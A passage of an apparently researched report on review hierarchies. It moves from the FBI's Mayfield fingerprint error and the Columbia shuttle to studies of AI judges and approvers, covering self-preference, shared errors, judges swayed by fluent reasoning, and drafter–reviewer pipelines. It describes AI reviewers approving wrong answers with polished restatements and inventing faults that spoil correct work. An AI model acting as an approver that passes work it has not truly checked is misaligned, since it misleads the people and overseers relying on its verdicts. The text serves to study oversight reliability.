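The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* attributes the examiners' error mainly to an extraordinary resemblance between the two men's fingerprints. As many as ten details of the print from Madrid were consistent with both men's fingers. Using the database made such a resemblance more likely to turn up, because it returns the closest lookalikes among millions of people, including people unconnected to the crime. One fingerprint expert had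 seen 25 to 30 mistaken identifications in 14 years on a professional board, and all but one began with a computer search. An approver of AI drafts may face a similar difficulty, since a language model's wrong answers tend to resemble right ones.

Of the 15 points of agreement Green had listed, the other five were not on Daoud's finger. They were blurs in the image that examiners took for details because they could see matching details in Mayfield's print. None of the five was among the seven features Green had marked before seeing Mayfield's print. The examiners' conclusion had affected what they saw as evidence for it, much as the seniors' decisions had biased their recognition of evidence in the audit experiments.

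Investigators disagreed about whether the verification had been compromised. Seven outside experts, whom the FBI convened for two days in June 2004, thought it had. They described the later examinations as "tainted" because the examiners knew Green's conclusion, and some wrote that those examiners were not expected to disagree. They recommended blind verification, in which the verifier does not know what the first examiner decided.

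The Inspector General had more time and more material, and did not find enough evidence that the procedure had biased Massey. Massey declined an interview, and he had left no notes because the FBI did not require any. But he had waited for Mayfield's original inked prints instead of relying on screen images, and he didn't depend on Green for assignments or promotion. Several colleagues said he would not have let another examiner's opinion sway him.

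The Inspector General also gave weight to Moses, who had no colleagues at the FBI to please and still reached the same answer. This is a good argument that social pressure did not cause his agreement, but a weaker one that knowing the FBI's answer did not. In a later talk, Moses described the point at which his mind "shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". He evidently knew the FBI's conclusion before he reached his own view, so although he was an outsider, his review was not blind verification, which requires a checker who does not know the result.

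The three later experts all knew Green's conclusion and faced the same misleading resemblance, so the four opinions together were much weaker evidence than four independent ones would have been.

The Spanish police also knew the FBI's conclusion but still disagreed, and on April 13 they sent a report marked "negativo". The FBI's examiners looked again without asking why the Spanish disagreed, and two days later the laboratory declared itself "absolutely confident". Wieners flew to Madrid to explain the FBI's position. The Inspector General thought the laboratory should first have found out the Spanish police's reasons, then given the prints to a new examiner who had not committed to an answer.

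### When superiors defer

People who hypothesise that hierarchies let weak reasoning pass as approved work often assume that superiors defer to confident subordinates. Some of the evidence fits this assumption. Wieners, who outranked Green, told investigators that his high regard for Green's and Massey's skills had biased his review. Rocha became more comfortable with the damage assessment after Boeing's engineers told him by telephone that they were confident in it.

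The shuttle program's managers deferred to their engineers selectively. They accepted the team's conclusion that it saw no threat but denied its request for pictures. When the Spanish police disagreed with the FBI's laboratory, the laboratory did not defer. Both organizations accepted reassuring answers more readily than doubts or requests for more evidence, regardless of who was more senior.

That pattern comes from two failures and may not hold generally. Still, it suggests that a test of AI approvers should vary both how confidently a draft is worded and whether it gives the answer everyone is hoping for, because approvers may respond very differently to a confident "we can go ahead" and a confident "we have to stop".

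A reviewer's rank can also give them the right to object without the means to do so. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle program for money and could not do their own detailed analyses. In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's view, they had to either rubber-stamp the engineers' work or argue in committee against people who almost always knew more. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they had some formal authority but almost no real authority. During Columbia's last flight, one safety log recorded that an engineer from the safety contractor had been involved in the analysis and agreed with it. A reader of that log might have counted his agreement as a separate check.

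### Whether a second checker makes a difference

Wieners had led his unit since 2001, and although it had made thousands of identifications, he had never had to settle a disagreement between an examiner and a verifier. The Inspector General suggested that examiners may have been very careful because they knew someone would check their work, or that verification may have been a weak check.

Some arithmetic shows how far apart these explanations are. Suppose that the unit made 3,000 identifications, that 1% of them were wrong, and that verifiers caught half of all errors. The chance of 30 errors passing without a single objection would be about one in a billion. If verifiers caught only 5% of errors, it would be about 21%. If there were only 3 errors in the whole 3,000, even verifiers who caught half would have a 12.5% chance of never objecting. A perfect record of agreement thus rules out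 a good screen combined with frequent errors, but it can't distinguish careful first examiners from verifiers who miss nearly everything. (A supervisor below Wieners could also have settled some disputes, in which case the true number was not zero.)

The same caution applies to an AI approver that accepts almost everything, since its acceptance rate alone reveals nothing about its quality.

A second checker might also make the first one less careful, which would be the opposite of the Inspector General's first explanation. If one person working alone catches half of the errors, two independent people who work just as hard catch 75%. If each relaxes because the other is there, and their rates fall to 30%, together they catch 51%, barely more than one person working alone, even though their mistakes are still independent. The inquiry into the Mayfield case could not tell which way the effect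 ran at the FBI, but Agoglia and colleagues found that preparers write different files under different forms of review, which makes it likely that people adjust to the check they expect.

Blind verification is hard to achieve because a verifier who receives only matches can guess the first examiner's answer. To keep the verifier blind, the laboratory would also have to send comparisons that the first examiner had rejected. An AI system has the same weakness when it sends its approver only answers that a drafter considers ready, even if nobody tells the approver how confident the drafter was.

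Even if Green's verdict had been hidden, the two men's fingers would still have looked alike, and a blind verifier with Mayfield's print on the desk could have read the same five blurs as details. The outside experts' other main criticism, which addresses this problem more directly, was that Green had not fully analyzed the print from Madrid before searching the database, so he saw the candidate before he had settled what he was trying to match. Requiring a verifier to write down what the original evidence shows before seeing the proposed answer protects against the influence of both the first examiner's verdict and the answer itself. The experts also asked for fuller notes, including an explanation of every discrepancy, which would have shown later reviewers what Massey had actually checked.

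The verdicts available to a checker also matter. When FBI examiners could neither confirm nor exclude a suspect, they usually declared the print "no value", so investigators never learned that there was a possible suspect. The Inspector General's consultants thought that after a terrible crime, this practice could push an examiner with a borderline comparison toward declaring a match, for fear of letting a terrorist go. The Inspector General recommended using "inconclusive" more often. A form that offers only a match or a useless print gives the examiner no way to report uncertainty, and an approval step that offers only "accept" and "reject" has the same flaw.

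Independent checking does seem to work when the checker has the means to do it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited the example of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit with about 2,200 technical staff that reviews launches for the US Air Force. Its engineers follow each launch from the design requirements through to the post-launch analysis. They have their own laboratories and test data, and they aren't responsible for schedule or cost. The Board credited this work with significantly reducing engineering errors and gave a failure rate of 2.9% for the launches under review, against 14.6% in the commercial sector. Military and commercial launches differ in other ways, so the review can't explain the whole gap. But these reviewers produced their own evidence before they signed, which the shuttle's safety staff could not do.

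## Tests of AI judges: self-preference, shared errors and persuasive reasoning

The examiners who agreed about Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint knew their colleague's answer and also faced the same misleading resemblance, so it is hard to say which caused their error. Researchers can separate such causes in AI models by showing a model the same answer hundreds of times and changing only the name on it or the reasoning that comes with it.

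Most of these experiments use a judge, a model that scores an answer, picks the better of two, or marks an answer as correct or incorrect. This is the central part of an approver's job, though in a test nobody acts on the verdict. Early research mostly tested whether judges favor their own work, which would be a problem for the many systems that use the same model to draft and approve. By 2026, two other problems looked larger. Different judges make the same mistakes, and many accept flawed reasoning when it is well written.

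### Why self-preference is hard to measure

One test for self-preference is to show a judge two unsigned answers, one of them its own, and count how often it chooses its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) ran this test on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using summaries of 2,000 news articles. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because judges often favor an answer for its position. When the order changed, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time and Llama 2 reversed it 89% of the time. All three models chose their own summaries disproportionately often.

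A judge may pick its own summary because it is the better one. Panickssery and colleagues had no human ratings to rule this out, but they noticed that the models' preferences could not all reflect quality alone. If GPT-4 picks its own summary over GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and both models judge by quality alone, GPT-3.5 should pick its own 30% of the time. In the experiment, the two figures for each pair of models added up to more than 100%, so at least one judge in each pair was not judging by quality alone. The cause may still have been a preference for a style, since a model that writes short summaries may prefer short summaries whoever wrote them.

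Panickssery and colleagues suspected that AI judges favor their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. After further training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges prefer their own answers because those answers are better, using mathematics, factual knowledge and programming questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the times it chose its own answer. Most of the self-preference in strong models was justified because their own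 answers were correct, and models that solved more problems were also better judges.

But when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Both results can be true because the model was seldom wrong. The 86% matters more for an approver that uses the same model as the drafter, because the approver's job is to stop wrong drafts.

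### The same vote for another model's wrong answer

The 86% could reflect favoritism, but it could also reflect the difficulty of the problems. A model usually gets a problem wrong because it finds the problem hard, and then it will also have trouble telling a right answer from a wrong one, so it might have voted for a wrong answer no matter who wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They start from questions on which the judge's own answer is wrong, or clearly worse, and a reference model's answer is right. The judge compares the two, and they record the probability that it votes for its own. Then they replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer to the same question from a third model and record the probability of a vote for that. The judge has no answer of its own in this comparison, so a vote for the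 wrong one must have some other cause. Averaged over all such questions,

self-preference = P(vote for own wrong answer) − P(vote for another model's wrong answer)

A few of their results show how much the control matters:

| Judge and task | Vote for own wrong or worse answer | Vote for another model's | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54% | 34% | +20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65% | 42% | +23 |
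| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 21% | 25% | −4 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 49% | 67% | −18 |

Without the control, Qwen2.5-72B would appear to have a 54-point bias, but 34 of those points come from votes that any wrong answer would have received.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this test to reruns of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant. The GPT-4 row comes from a rerun of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment in which GPT-5 judged which summaries were worse. On both sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's.

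The judges varied widely around this average, with some favoring themselves and others doing the opposite. After the control, seven of the eleven still favored themselves on factual questions, but only two did in mathematics. The seven included all five sizes of Qwen2.5, and the largest models had some of the largest biases on factual questions. Some of these figures rest on little data because strong models make few mistakes to study. For example, the 20-point figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from 20 problems.

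Roytburg and colleagues attribute the 89.6% to the judge's uncertainty. But the votes would look the same if the judge were certain that the wrong answer was right, because a judge that makes the same mistake will vote for that answer whichever model wrote it. They also found that a judge's votes were about as divided over its own wrong answers as over other models', which fits both explanations.

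Either way, the result gives some reason to doubt an AI judge's approval, because Qwen2.5-72B gave a third of its vote to other models' wrong answers even with the right answer next to them. Replacing it with a judge from another company would remove the self-preference, but the new judge might find the same problems just as hard.

Another way to control for quality is to compare equally good answers, as *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does. Two AI judges scored answers to 100 everyday requests, and 20 other models then compared pairs with almost the same score. The study measured self-preference as how often a model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, minus how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored the others and three were close to neutral.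 LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answers 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

A designer who knows only that drafter and approver are the same model therefore can't tell whether the approver will be too kind or too harsh. (Some of these gaps may be real differences in quality, since "equally good" here rests on the scores of two other models.)

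### Telling the judge whose work it is

In all these tests, the judge can only infer who wrote each text. In a working system, its instructions often include this information. Panickssery and colleagues also tested summaries with correct or incorrect author labels. On one of their two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary carried their own name.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested how "self" and "other" labels affect the judgments of ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. To exclude the effect of writing style, they had each model pick 20 story elements, such as a character or an event, from a fixed list of 200 instead of writing text. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.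 The selections still reflected each model's preferences, and a simple classifier could identify the model behind a selection about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. Most of this advantage was deserved, since the models that rated themselves highly also tended to get high scores from the others. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and each judge's strictness, and left out two judges that gave almost everything the same score, the remaining advantage was 0.003 points.

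Then they told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the time the label was false. The same selection scored 0.43 points higher with the "own" label than with the "other" label, and all ten judges shifted in this direction. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised scores, and GPT-5.5 only lowered them. The true author made a difference of just 0.02 points, which is less surprising given that Chae and colleagues had chosen pairs of selections that each judge scored about equally when it didn't know the author.

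The effect was smaller and less consistent on research proposals. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered feasibility scores by about 0.1.

A designer can control the label, unlike the approver's training. An approver that continues the drafter's conversation, or is told to check "your answer", receives something like the "own" label. Telling it that another model wrote the draft should make it stricter, at least on matters of taste. Chae and colleagues did not test answers that are either right or wrong, and a stricter approver may also reject more good drafts. A shift of less than half a point would change the decision only for drafts near the pass mark.

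### Mistakes that judges share

Self-preference depends on who wrote an answer, or who the judge thinks wrote it. Even an approver with no self-preference and no idea who wrote a draft will accept a false claim in it if it shares the drafter's false belief. Hiding the author's name doesn't prevent these shared errors, because they depend on what the draft says.

AI judges can share many of their errors. In Kohli's panel of nine judges from seven developers, errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was worth only 2.18 independent votes. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. People may disagree about pairs such as "A man is tuning a guitar on stage" and "A man is about to perform", so Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

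Individually, the nine judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on less than one item, but they were all wrong on 51 (5.1%). All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items, and that verdict was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, hardly better than the 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. On two further sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel.

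For a drafter and an approver, the useful figure is how often the approver would be wrong when the drafter is. It follows from the two error rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation *ρ* between their errors:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong on 31.7% of the items and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 32.4%, with a correlation of 0.603. Both were therefore wrong on 23.4% of the items, which means that when Claude was wrong, Gemini was wrong too 74% of the time. With independent errors it would have been 32%. Two models from the same developer, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, had a correlation of 0.437, which gives 64%. Choosing an approver from a different company would have been the worse choice here. Across the whole panel, pairs from the same developer had only slightly higher correlations than pairs from different ones. (Because there are three possible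 labels, two judges can be wrong in different ways, so Gemini would have endorsed Claude's wrong answer at most 74% of the time.)

Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering slightly raised the average correlation, to 0.456. When the task was instead to choose the better of two chatbot replies, the average correlation was 0.440.

A verdict counts as wrong here if it differs from the one most people gave. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, about half of the verdicts were "contradiction", a label that people gave to only 16.5% of all items. The judges may share a broader idea of what counts as a contradiction without reasoning badly. But disputed items don't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. By a rough estimate, ten human annotators would be worth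 between 4.0 and 5.8.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found the same pattern in newer judges. They had Jev, a cheap model that returns only the probability of each permitted answer, make over 5,000 marking decisions on work ranging from chemistry answers to learners' essays. Three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made the same decisions separately. On the errors that Jev was most confident about, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's answer. If the models' errors had been independent, 50.3% would have matched. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated these errors.

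Rao and Callison-Burch then calculated the effect of letting Jev decide the cases it was sure of and pass the rest to a language model. This saved a lot of money but raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with a cutoff chosen using the right answers. As in Kohli's study, an error here means a mark that differs from the human one, and the judges may share a marking convention. On six of the seven sets with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower marks than people did.

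None of this agreement came from deference, because the judges never saw one another's verdicts. Blind verification would therefore not reduce it.

### When the judge can read the reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Showing this reasoning to the approver gives it more to check, but can also make the drafter's mistakes look justified.

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess the same answers with and without the reasoning behind them. Judges replied only "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct, and "uncertain" otherwise. In one setting, Qwen3-32B answered 35.6% of 500 factual questions correctly, and the smaller Qwen3-8B judged all 500 answers. It replied "certain" to 63.8% of them when it saw the answers alone and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning.

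Most of the additional passes went to wrong answers. When Qwen3-8B could see the reasoning, the share of the answers it passed that were right fell from 42% to 38%, barely above the 36% of all the answers that were right. Even without the reasoning, its approval multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.3. With the reasoning, the multiplier fell to 1.1.

Stronger judges were harder to sway, but only when certain models wrote the drafts. The table gives each judge's false approval rate for drafts by Qwen3-32B and by the stronger DeepSeek-V3.1, calculated from Tu and colleagues' counts.

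| Judge | Qwen3-32B's drafts: answer only | With reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's drafts: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 91% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 38% | 17% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48% | 39% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 2% | 12% | 63% |

When reviewing Qwen3-32B's drafts, DeepSeek-V3.1 used the reasoning to catch errors it had missed when it saw only the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed almost no wrong answers either way, but it also withheld approval from 71% of the right answers without the reasoning and 79% with it.

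Every judge became far more lenient with DeepSeek-V3.1's drafts. When GPT-4o saw only the answer, its approval multiplied the odds that the answer was right by 5.5, but by only 1.1 when it also read the reasoning. Tu and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning is so plausible and well organized that it convinces judges even when the answer is wrong.

Tu and colleagues tested what the judges were responding to by inserting four true but irrelevant statements, such as the boiling point of water and the number of bones in an adult, into reasoning by Qwen3-8B. When the statements came at the start, Qwen3-8B's pass rate fell from 91% to 61%, GPT-4o's from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 24% to 1%. Putting them at the end lowered Qwen3-8B's and GPT-4o's pass rates less. A judge could reasonably take rambling as a sign of an unreliable drafter, but DeepSeek-V3.1 was far too strict,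 since 45% of the answers were right. These judges seem to have been responding partly to how smoothly the reasoning read.

Authorship mattered much less. Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its own answers when it judged each one immediately after giving it. In a fresh session, it passed 61.7% when given its earlier reasoning along with the answers, and 53.7% when given the answers alone. A fresh session therefore offers little protection if the judge is also given the drafter's reasoning.

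The judges in these tests had to answer without thinking first, which probably made them easier to persuade. Judges did considerably better on a different kind of error in *C²-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026). Mittal and Arike took 450 mathematics solutions in which human checkers had approved every step, and had a language model rewrite one step in the middle of each so that it still sounded plausible but no longer followed. The judge saw the solution up to that step and said whether the step was sound. On a second run, it saw the original step instead.

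| Judge | Invalid steps accepted | Sound steps rejected | Factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.3% | 29.6% | 13 |
| o4-mini | 8.0% | 10.4% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.3% | 11.4% | 5 |

These are good approvals. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, accepted 94% of its own wrong factual answers after reading the reasoning for them.

One difference is that Mittal and Arike pointed the judge to a single step. Another is that a faulty step in a proof conflicts with what is already on the page, so a careful reader can find it without looking anything up. In one of Tu and colleagues' examples, by contrast, the drafter is asked for a fact, the name of the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. It puts the song on the wrong album, says it believes her name is Amanda Kessel, calls her a fan of the band and settles on that name. The correct answer is Lisa Stelly. The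 reasoning doesn't contradict itself, so a judge that doesn't already know the answer can only go by how it sounds.

Even in mathematics, the judges did worse when they had to search for errors. Given whole solutions, they reported an error in 88% to 94% of the flawed ones but identified the faulty step in only 56% to 68%. They also reported errors in 40% to 55% of the flawless solutions. An approver like this will stop most bad work, but its critique will often point to the wrong place.

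The judges were worst at noticing missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave the solutions about 3 out of 4 for completeness. This is especially worrying for hierarchies, because agents handing off work are more likely to leave out a step than to replace it with a false one.

### Why a judge's score may not carry over to an approver

A judge's false approval rate depends on the drafts as well as the judge. *Checking the Checkers*, the survey of verifier errors, cites results for a model that had to check answers without a reference solution. The share of wrong answers it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers became stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A company that upgrades its drafter but not its approver may therefore end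 up with a much weaker check, even though the approver's test results haven't changed.

Most self-preference tests also differ from approval because the judge compares two answers, and in the tests of harmful self-preference one of them is right. An approver usually sees a single draft, and errors may be harder to notice without a second answer for comparison. On the other hand, the judges in these experiments had no tools. An approver with a search engine might find the name of the woman in the Green Day video in seconds, and the drafter's confident account of Amanda Kessel would then have little influence.

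A verdict changes the work only if the drafter acts on it. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, Flash-Lite kept most of the correct answers that it had wrongly rejected, so its errors as a judge did much less harm than a test of its judgments alone would suggest. A correct rejection can also fail to improve the work if the drafter can't fix the problem. An experiment on whether review improves the work therefore has to let the drafter respond.

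## Experiments in which one model drafts and another reviews

Once the drafter can respond to a review, the process can fail in three ways. The approver can accept wrong work, the drafter can ignore correct criticism, or the drafter can obey mistaken criticism. Only accepting wrong work is laundering in the strict sense, because the work then carries an approval it hasn't earned. In the other two cases the work stays bad or gets worse, but no reviewer has vouched for it. (It becomes laundering if the system then releases the result as "reviewed".)

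Fixing one of these failures can worsen another. For example, a drafter that acts on every criticism will correct more errors but also spoil more good work. Final accuracy alone can't show which of the three failures occurred, so the most useful experiments follow each draft through its review.

### What three reviewers' approvals were worth

In the olympiad experiment, Tanveer gave the same 100 Flash-Lite solutions to three reviewers, so any difference in the results comes from the reviewer. No reviewer saw the correct answer or checked the revision that followed a rejection. A program graded the final answers.

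| Reviewer | Drafts approved | Approved drafts that were right | Drafts rejected | Rejected drafts that were wrong | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Flash-Lite (the drafter's own model) | 41 | 34 (83%) | 59 | 41 (69%) | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b (another family) | 72 | 51 (71%) | 28 | 27 (96%) | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (weak) | 98 | 52 (53%) | 2 | 2 | 52% |

Flash-Lite, the strictest reviewer, approved only 7 of the 48 wrong drafts, so its approval made the odds that an answer was right 4.5 times as high. Approval by gpt-oss-20b made those odds 2.2 times as high, and approval by Llama made them 1.04 times as high.

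The reviewers' ranking was reversed for rejections. The drafts that gpt-oss-20b rejected were almost always wrong, while nearly a third of those Flash-Lite rejected were correct. Since this system acts only on rejections, gpt-oss-20b improved the final answers more. A system that withheld rejected answers instead of revising them might do better with Flash-Lite, because the remaining answers would be fewer but more reliable.

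Llama's approvals are the clearest case of laundering, because they read like the result of a check but were almost no evidence that an answer was correct. In one case, Llama wrote that "the area of this circle is correctly calculated" and endorsed a final answer of 6, when the right answer was 133. Tanveer picked this example for its clarity, but describes such polished restatements of the drafter's reasoning as a recurring problem in Llama's reviews.

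The ranking of the two better reviewers is less certain than it looks in the table, because Tanveer counted 16 unreadable reviews from gpt-oss-20b as approvals. Without them, the model approved only 56 drafts. Of those 56, 91% were right if all 16 drafts with unreadable reviews were wrong, and 63% were right if all 16 were right. If at least 12 of the 16 were wrong, gpt-oss-20b's approvals were right at least as often as Flash-Lite's.

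A limit on the provider's service caused these failures. In a first run, it had cut off 29% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews, so Tanveer showed every reviewer only the last 2,000 characters of a long solution. All three reviewers might therefore never see an error in an early step. The change also affected Llama, which had mostly returned empty text when given the longer prompt.

### The same model or another family

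Tanveer's results are weak evidence that a reviewer from another model family is better than self-review. The difference in final accuracy between self-review and review by gpt-oss-20b was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.238). The comparison also used only one reviewer of each kind, and the two may differ in ability as well as family. Llama, which also came from another family, was useless as a reviewer.

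Flash-Lite was too harsh on its own work, so its problem was not self-preference either. Its critiques sometimes invented faults. In one case, its draft correctly gave the number of circles as 17. Its review disputed this by citing a theorem about the nine-point circle, and Flash-Lite then changed the answer to 7.

A model can check its own work more effectively when it can run commands. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer. Luo and colleagues used language models to find where in each run the agent first had a complete solution, then replayed the run up to that point and graded the solution with the task's official tests.

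The agents checked their solutions in over 99% of runs. On average, their checks exposed an error in 61% of the wrong solutions and passed 90% of the right ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time.

Even so, only 52% of the solutions that passed were right, nearly the same as for those Llama approved. But the terminal tasks were harder for the agents that attempted them. Judging from the averages, only about 31% of first solutions were right, so passing a check raised the chance of being right from about 31% to 52%, while Llama's approval raised it from 52% to 53%.

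These agents had no separate approver and checked their work in the same conversation where they did it. The later work still raised accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one.

### What happens after a rejection

Tanveer recorded what became of every rejected draft:

| Outcome of the rejection | Flash-Lite as reviewer | gpt-oss-20b as reviewer |
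|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 9 | 12 |
| Wrong answer became another wrong answer | 23 | 12 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 | 3 |
| Right answer stayed the same | 15 | 1 |
| Right answer became wrong | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 59 | 28 |

Flash-Lite identified 41 of its own wrong drafts and repaired 9 of them. When gpt-oss-20b was the reviewer, it identified 27 wrong drafts, and Flash-Lite repaired 12. When Flash-Lite changed an answer, the new answer was right 26% of the time after its own criticism and 50% of the time after gpt-oss-20b's. That could be because the outside critiques were better, or because gpt-oss-20b caught errors that were easier to fix. The gap could also be due to chance, since the numbers are small.

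Rejected answers remained much less reliable than approved ones even after revision. When Flash-Lite reviewed itself, 24 of the 59 rejected answers ended up correct (41%), compared with 83% of the approved ones. For gpt-oss-20b, the figures were 46% and 71%. If a system labels all 100 answers "reviewed", users can't see this difference, even though the system has a record of which answers its reviewer approved and could report it without extra work.

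Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found a similar problem in two settings without a separate approver. In one, three agents saw each other's answers and could change their own over five rounds. In the other, a single agent reviewed its own answer once. Across 14 combinations of model, test and method, 53% to 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

Those percentages sound worse than they are because they count changes from one wrong answer to another together with changes from a right answer to a wrong one. Only the second kind lowers accuracy, though the first still takes time. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated competition math problems, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy rose from 37% to 45%.

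Nilayam and colleagues say that fewer than 2% of the changes started from a right answer, but their own figures suggest that this can't be true everywhere. When GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, it changed 22% of them, and about a third of the changes ended in a right answer. That alone should have raised accuracy by about 7 points, but accuracy fell by 2 points, so roughly 9 in every 100 answers must have gone from right to wrong.

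The paper also counts any change of answer as "detection", including changes unrelated to noticing an error. Most of its models date from 2025 or earlier. Its more lasting point is that a revision is a new draft that can contain new errors, and a reviewer who found the old error hasn't checked the new answer.

### Correct criticism that changes nothing

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured uptake on 4,181 competition problems, with gpt-oss-120b in every role. In its pipeline, a planner outlines a solution, an executor works out the answer, and a reviewer either agrees or sends the work back, for at most two rounds. The study compared this pipeline with an open discussion in which three peers work on one shared answer and can submit it only if all three approve.

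Every arrangement except the one-shot model could submit up to three times, and a grader with the answer key gave a hint after a wrong submission.

| Arrangement | Right on first submission | Right in the end | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one attempt | 56.8% | 56.8% | 18,000 |
| Single agent with retries | 57.4% | 78.8% | 48,000 |
| Planner, executor and reviewer | 72.8% | 85.2% | 400,000 |
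| Open discussion | 78.6% | 89.2% | 616,000 |

In the end, the pipeline solved 6.4% more of the problems than the single agent but used over eight times as many tokens, or about 5.5 million for each additional problem. On first submissions, which are a better guide to a system that has no answer key, the pipeline led by 15 points. This is good evidence that a pipeline built entirely from one model can help. It is weaker evidence that the reviewer helps, because the pipeline also added a planner and the single agent never received a comparable budget. On the two easiest difficulty levels, working in a team added at most 2 points.

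The pipeline's reviewer looks better than the peers if one counts only how often its objections were right, and much worse if one follows what happened next:

| Measure | Pipeline | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Objections that were correct | 86% | 64% |
| Wrong answers that drew an objection | 75% | 87% |
| Correct objections after which the next answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct objections that led to a right answer | 5% | 29% |
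| Mistaken objections after which the right answer survived | 92% | 71% |

In one run, the executor answered 1 when asked for the largest starting value that keeps a sequence bounded. The reviewer objected twice, explained that slightly larger values also work, and proposed a replacement. But the reviewer had no power to stop the submission, and the pipeline submitted 1. The proposed replacement was very slightly too small, so using it would also have produced a wrong answer.

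That run fits a wider pattern in which low uptake explains only part of the difference in repairs. Open discussion acted on correct objections 2.8 times as often as the pipeline, and when it changed an answer, it was twice as likely to reach the right one (31% against 15%). If the pipeline had acted on every correct objection at its existing success rate, it would still have repaired only about 15% of the errors its reviewer caught.

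The pipeline also resisted mistaken criticism better. Counting both the answers it fixed and the ones it spoiled, review within each attempt raised the share of right answers by 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 points in open discussion, a far smaller gap than the one in uptake. The comparison is imperfect because more of the pipeline's reviews were of problems it had already failed, but it suggests that much of open discussion's lead came from better answers before any vote.

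The published counts also allow a rough estimate of how informative the approvals were. About 64% of the answers that the pipeline's reviewer approved were right, compared with 36% of all the answers it reviewed. For the peers in open discussion, the figures were about 78% and 48%. The odds that an answer was right were therefore about 3.2 times as high after approval in the pipeline, and 3.8 times as high in open discussion. As in Tanveer's experiment, the stricter reviewers' approvals were more informative, though their objections were more often mistaken.

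### Attempts to raise uptake

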